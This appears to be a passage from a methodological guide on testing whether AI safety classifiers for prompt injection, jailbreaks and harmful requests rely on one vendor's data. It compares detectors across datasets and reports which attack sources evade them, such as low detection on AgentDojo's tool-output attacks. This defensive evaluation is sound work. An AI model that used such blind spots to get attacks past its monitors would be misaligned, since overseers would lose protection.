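Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing it produces a slightly different safeguard from the same data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, varied only the seed to measure how much scores differed between otherwise identical training runs. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from having a limited number of test items.

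Using the same seed for both versions doesn't remove this noise, because the two runs diverge as soon as they see different prompts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) retrained a safety classifier with about 22,000 extra examples and the same seed. Its F1, averaged over the classes, rose by 0.005, which the paper treats as noise. That is probably right, but one run of each version can't show how large the noise is.

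The developer should therefore train each version several times. For each run, it subtracts the average score on the other-source sets from the score on the vendor's test. In the example, the average result is 15.5 points with the vendor's data and 8 without it, and the difference is again 7.5. If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error from k runs of each version is:

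standard error from training = √(2²/k + 2²/k)

This is 2.8 points with one run of each version and 1.3 with five.

Repeated runs can't correct for an unrepresentative test. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) separates the error that changes from run to run, which averaging reduces, from the error that all runs share because they use the same test items. Suppose the choice of test authors adds a standard error of 3 points. With five runs of each version, the total standard error is √(3² + 1.3²), or 3.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 14 points. With twenty runs of each, the total would still be 3.1 points. After the first few runs, the developer would do better to pay for more test authors than for more training runs.

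### Adding the vendor's data back in steps

A dose-response test measures how the gain grows with the amount of vendor data. The developer trains versions with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% of the vendor's prompts, adding replacement prompts to keep the total constant. Each larger sample of vendor prompts should contain the smaller ones. Geva and colleagues used similar steps when they added back a prolific author's items.

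The results might look like this (the figures are invented, and the top and bottom rows match the earlier example):

| Vendor's data in training | Vendor's test | Average of other sources | Vendor-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 75% | 0 |
| 10% | 88% | 75.5% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 90% | 76% | 6 points |
| 30% | 91% | 76% | 7 points |
| 100% | 92% | 76.5% | 7.5 points |

A single gain of 7.5 points could be due to an odd training run, but chance is much less likely to produce a rise at every step. The first tenth of the data accounts for 60% of the gain (4.5/7.5). This would make sense if the safeguard had learned a few common templates, since a thousand prompts would contain many examples of each. In that case, the developer couldn't make the vendor's test independent by buying half as much training data. A more gradual rise would suggest many different scenarios and habits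 that each appear in only a few prompts.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the developer draws the samples. A random tenth of the prompts probably includes some by every prolific author, while a random tenth of the authors leaves most of them out. Sampling both ways shows whether the gain comes from the firm's shared methods or from particular people. If one author's prompts produce most of the gain on other authors' tests, the shared methods are probably the cause. The curve can also flatten because the score is near 100%, so the test needs some hard prompts.

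### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer with several vendors can use leave-one-vendor-out training, which means retraining the safeguard once for each vendor, without that vendor's data. Fomin's study is the most thorough of this kind on safety prompts, though it left out research datasets rather than vendors' data. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which classify a prompt using a weighted sum of inputs (here, a language model's internal activity).

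In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the pooled prompts into five parts and tested a classifier on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset was in both the training and test data. With Llama-3.1-8B, as mentioned earlier, AUC (the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one) fell from 0.996 under this method to 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points and was largest for the two smallest.

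Part of the drop may come from differences in calibration. The 0.912 is calculated from the combined scores of many classifiers, each trained with a different dataset left out, and the same score may not mean the same thing in each. The best threshold for blocking a prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

The accuracy on single datasets avoids combining scores in this way. Six datasets had official test sets, which allowed Fomin to compare accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

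| Dataset | Content | In training | Left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
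| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps may mean little. The Enron emails are all harmless, so their gap consists entirely of false positives, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. This shows that a source of harmless text can also make the test set dependent on the training data.

The effect of leaving out a dataset also varied with the language model. When trained without InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the classifier based on Llama still detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, but the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

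Fomin also looked for the cause of the gap. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contained the information needed for a shortcut. Fomin then examined the 50 most heavily weighted features of a safeguard built on more interpretable inputs, and classed fourteen of them as shortcuts because they lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. But deleting all fourteen changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

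Seven attempts to make the classifiers ignore the source also failed to close the gap. They included training against a second model trained to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, and balancing the kinds of attack. Accuracy on left-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information about source was apparently also information about harm. Removing a vendor's habits from a safeguard's training data would probably be just as hard. Getting data from more varied sources looks more promising, although Fomin didn't test that.

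Unlike the matched design, Fomin's left datasets out without replacing them. Some of each gap may therefore come from missing kinds of attack.

### When the remaining vendors share its methods

Leaving out one vendor's data understates dependence if the training data includes similar prompts from other vendors. Suppose Vendors A and B use the same subcontractor. Without A's data, the detection rate on A's test falls only from 92% to 89%, because the safeguard still learns the same templates from B's prompts. Without either vendor's data, it falls to 80%. A developer that left out only A's data would report an effect of 3 points, although familiarity with the templates raises the detection rate by 12. Replacing A's data with data from B would also hide the effect.

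Fomin warns of this problem and gives a possible example. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, and their prompts produce similar activity in the model. Average accuracy on the two datasets was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out together. Part of this drop must come from losing the two main sources of plain harmful requests, regardless of who wrote them. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the datasets of hidden instructions, lowered accuracy by only about 1 point more than leaving them out one at a time.

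The developer should therefore group related vendors and leave out each whole group, with matched replacements. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) screened research datasets before treating them as unseen. It counted how many of a dataset's prompts shared a run of 13 words with the other datasets, and measured how close each prompt was to its nearest neighbour in embedding space. Fourteen datasets passed both checks. This method finds copied and reworded prompts but could miss a shared template, so the developer also needs the vendors' records of subcontractors and seeds. If a source classifier often confuses two vendors, that is another reason to group them.

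### How the loss depends on the pair of sources

A safeguard may lose a lot when one source replaces another, and much less when a third does. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guard called LEG on each of three research datasets and tested it on all three. These are the F1 scores of the largest version, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | AEGIS 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
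|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

The safeguard scores highest on each test when its training data comes from the same dataset as the test. Training on another dataset lowers the score by between 6 points (WildGuardMix in place of AEGIS) and 20 points (ToxicChat in place of WildGuardMix).

With three datasets, it is possible to apply the formula for the vendor-specific gain. One dataset takes the vendor's place, another supplies the replacement data, and the remaining one provides the other-source test. The results, calculated before rounding, are:

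| Dataset | Replacement | Gain on its own test | Gain on the remaining test | Source-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 6.0 | 8.3 | −2.4 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | 9.5 | 11.5 | −2.0 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS 2.0 | 8.7 | −8.3 | 17.0 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 20.2 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS 2.0 | 8.6 | −11.5 | 20.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 16.9 | −3.6 | 20.5 |

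AEGIS seems to have been better training data in general, because replacing it lowered the guard's score by 6 to 10 points on AEGIS's own test and by slightly more on a test from an unrelated source. The drop on AEGIS's own test alone would have suggested that the guard depended on AEGIS. Judging by the variation between runs, the small negative gains are about one standard error from zero. For WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, most or all of the benefit appeared only on their own tests.

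These calculations are only a rough guide to dependence, which Islam and Surdeanu were not trying to measure. They didn't match the datasets, and fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, which affects F1. About 10% of AEGIS's test prompts also share at least 90% of their content words with a WildGuardMix training prompt, which probably made WildGuardMix look like a better replacement than it was. That overlap can't explain the similar result with ToxicChat as the replacement, because only 0.2% of AEGIS's test prompts had such a close match in ToxicChat.

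The choice of detector can also matter. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two detectors over 12 combinations of training and test datasets, and the newer one was more accurate in eight. When trained on one of the datasets, the newer detector had a lower average false positive rate than the older one (33% versus 47%) but missed a larger share of attacks (26% versus 17%).

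### General skill or the vendor's habits

A developer might reasonably object that it bought the vendor's data to improve the safeguard, so a higher score is the intended result. Similar gains on tests from every source support this objection, while a gain on the vendor's test alone counts against it. Many cases will fall in between, with a gain of perhaps 9 points on the vendor's test and 5 on the others.

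In the UniGuard experiment, the added examples came with written safety policies, and the safeguard had to decide whether an AI agent had broken them. DynaBench, one of the other two benchmarks, also supplies policies. If the safeguard had learned to apply policies in general, its DynaBench score should have risen noticeably. It rose by 0.4 points, compared with 5.5 on PolicyGuardBench.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors, setting each one's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. One of them, PIGuard, has 1,116 inputs from the BIPIA benchmark in its training data. PIGuard detected 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks that it had not trained on, and the next best detector caught 57.2%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, PIGuard detected only 2.1%.

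PIGuard doesn't seem to have learned the wording of the attacks. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu hid the attacks in the output of software tools, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on the attacks didn't help once the surrounding text had changed.

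Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, had the best results in the study on both agent benchmarks, detecting 82.2% and 100% of attacks. Liu searched the relevant parts of its training data and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. The detector had trained on other people's examples of instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Training on one maker's attacks can therefore help a detector catch another's, at least when the inputs have a similar form. But this detector caught only 37.7% of BIPIA's attacks, and all these detectors differ in more than their training data.

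Testing a guard on new topics from the same source is a poor way to show that it generalizes. Islam and Surdeanu removed four harm topics from WildGuardMix's training data and retrained a smaller version of LEG. F1 changed by about 1 point or less on three of the topics, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright. When they trained the same version on AEGIS instead, it scored 11 points lower on the full WildGuardMix test. The guard may have done well on the three missing topics partly because it had still trained on other prompts written in the WildGuardMix style.

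A gain limited to the vendor's test can also come from differences in coverage rather than a lack of independence. If only the vendor supplies Korean attacks, for example, training on its data will mostly improve results on its own test, because no other test contains Korean. The developer should therefore calculate the gain within matched categories, and find or commission prompts from other sources for any category that only the vendor covers.

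Gains on every source can also be misleading, because the supposedly unrelated sources could share the vendor's writers, or the safeguard could have started to block more of everything. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, the extra examples raised the detection rate by 1.3 percentage points but the false positive rate by 2.7.

### When full retraining costs too much

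Training a large safeguard five times per version for each of several vendors may take too much compute. The substitute that needs the least compute is to keep a model's embeddings fixed and retrain only a small classifier on top of them. Each of Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes to train. The embeddings must come from a model that never trained on the vendor's data, or that data will influence both versions.

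A small classifier can overestimate the full safeguard's dependence. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), such classifiers were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on others. A small classifier can also underestimate dependence. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared small classifiers on fixed features with full retraining for image recognition. Full retraining was more accurate on familiar kinds of image (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59.3% against 66.2%). A model that can change its features may fit them more closely to its training source. The small classifier will also miss any habit that the embeddings don't represent, such as reusing a template with a new subject.

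A closer substitute is to start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the safeguard from before it was trained on the vendor's data. The developer continues training one copy with the vendor's data and another with the replacements. The whole model can change, and this takes much less compute than starting again. However, the checkpoint may already reflect the vendor's earlier work or synthetic data based on it. Also, if the real safeguard was trained on the vendor's prompts early on, later training may have weakened their effect, and a test that puts them last would overstate it. If the developer mixed all its data from the start, no suitable checkpoint exists.

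Some developers may prefer to retrain a smaller version of the safeguard. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, warn that tests on small models can misidentify the better dataset. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reversed the result. When they used a very low learning rate, a small model's results put 23 datasets in nearly the same order as those of a larger, carefully tuned model (correlation above 0.95). They studied general text prediction, so a very low learning rate may not work as a remedy for safeguards, but developers could easily check whether the vendor-specific gain persists when the learning rate changes.

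Influence functions can also estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how a model would respond to a tiny reduction in the weight of some training examples, then extrapolate to removing them completely. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compares such estimates with real retraining for groups of up to a quarter of the data. The estimates put the groups in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect. The tests used only logistic regression, and the paper shows that the pattern need not hold in general. For a large safeguard, influence functions are probably most useful for deciding which vendor's data to leave out first.

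The developer could check any of these substitutes by doing the full retraining for one vendor, preferably the largest, and seeing whether the substitute gives a similar vendor-specific gain. If the gain is 7.5 points with the full safeguard but 2 with the small classifier, the developer shouldn't rely on the small classifier to clear the other vendors.
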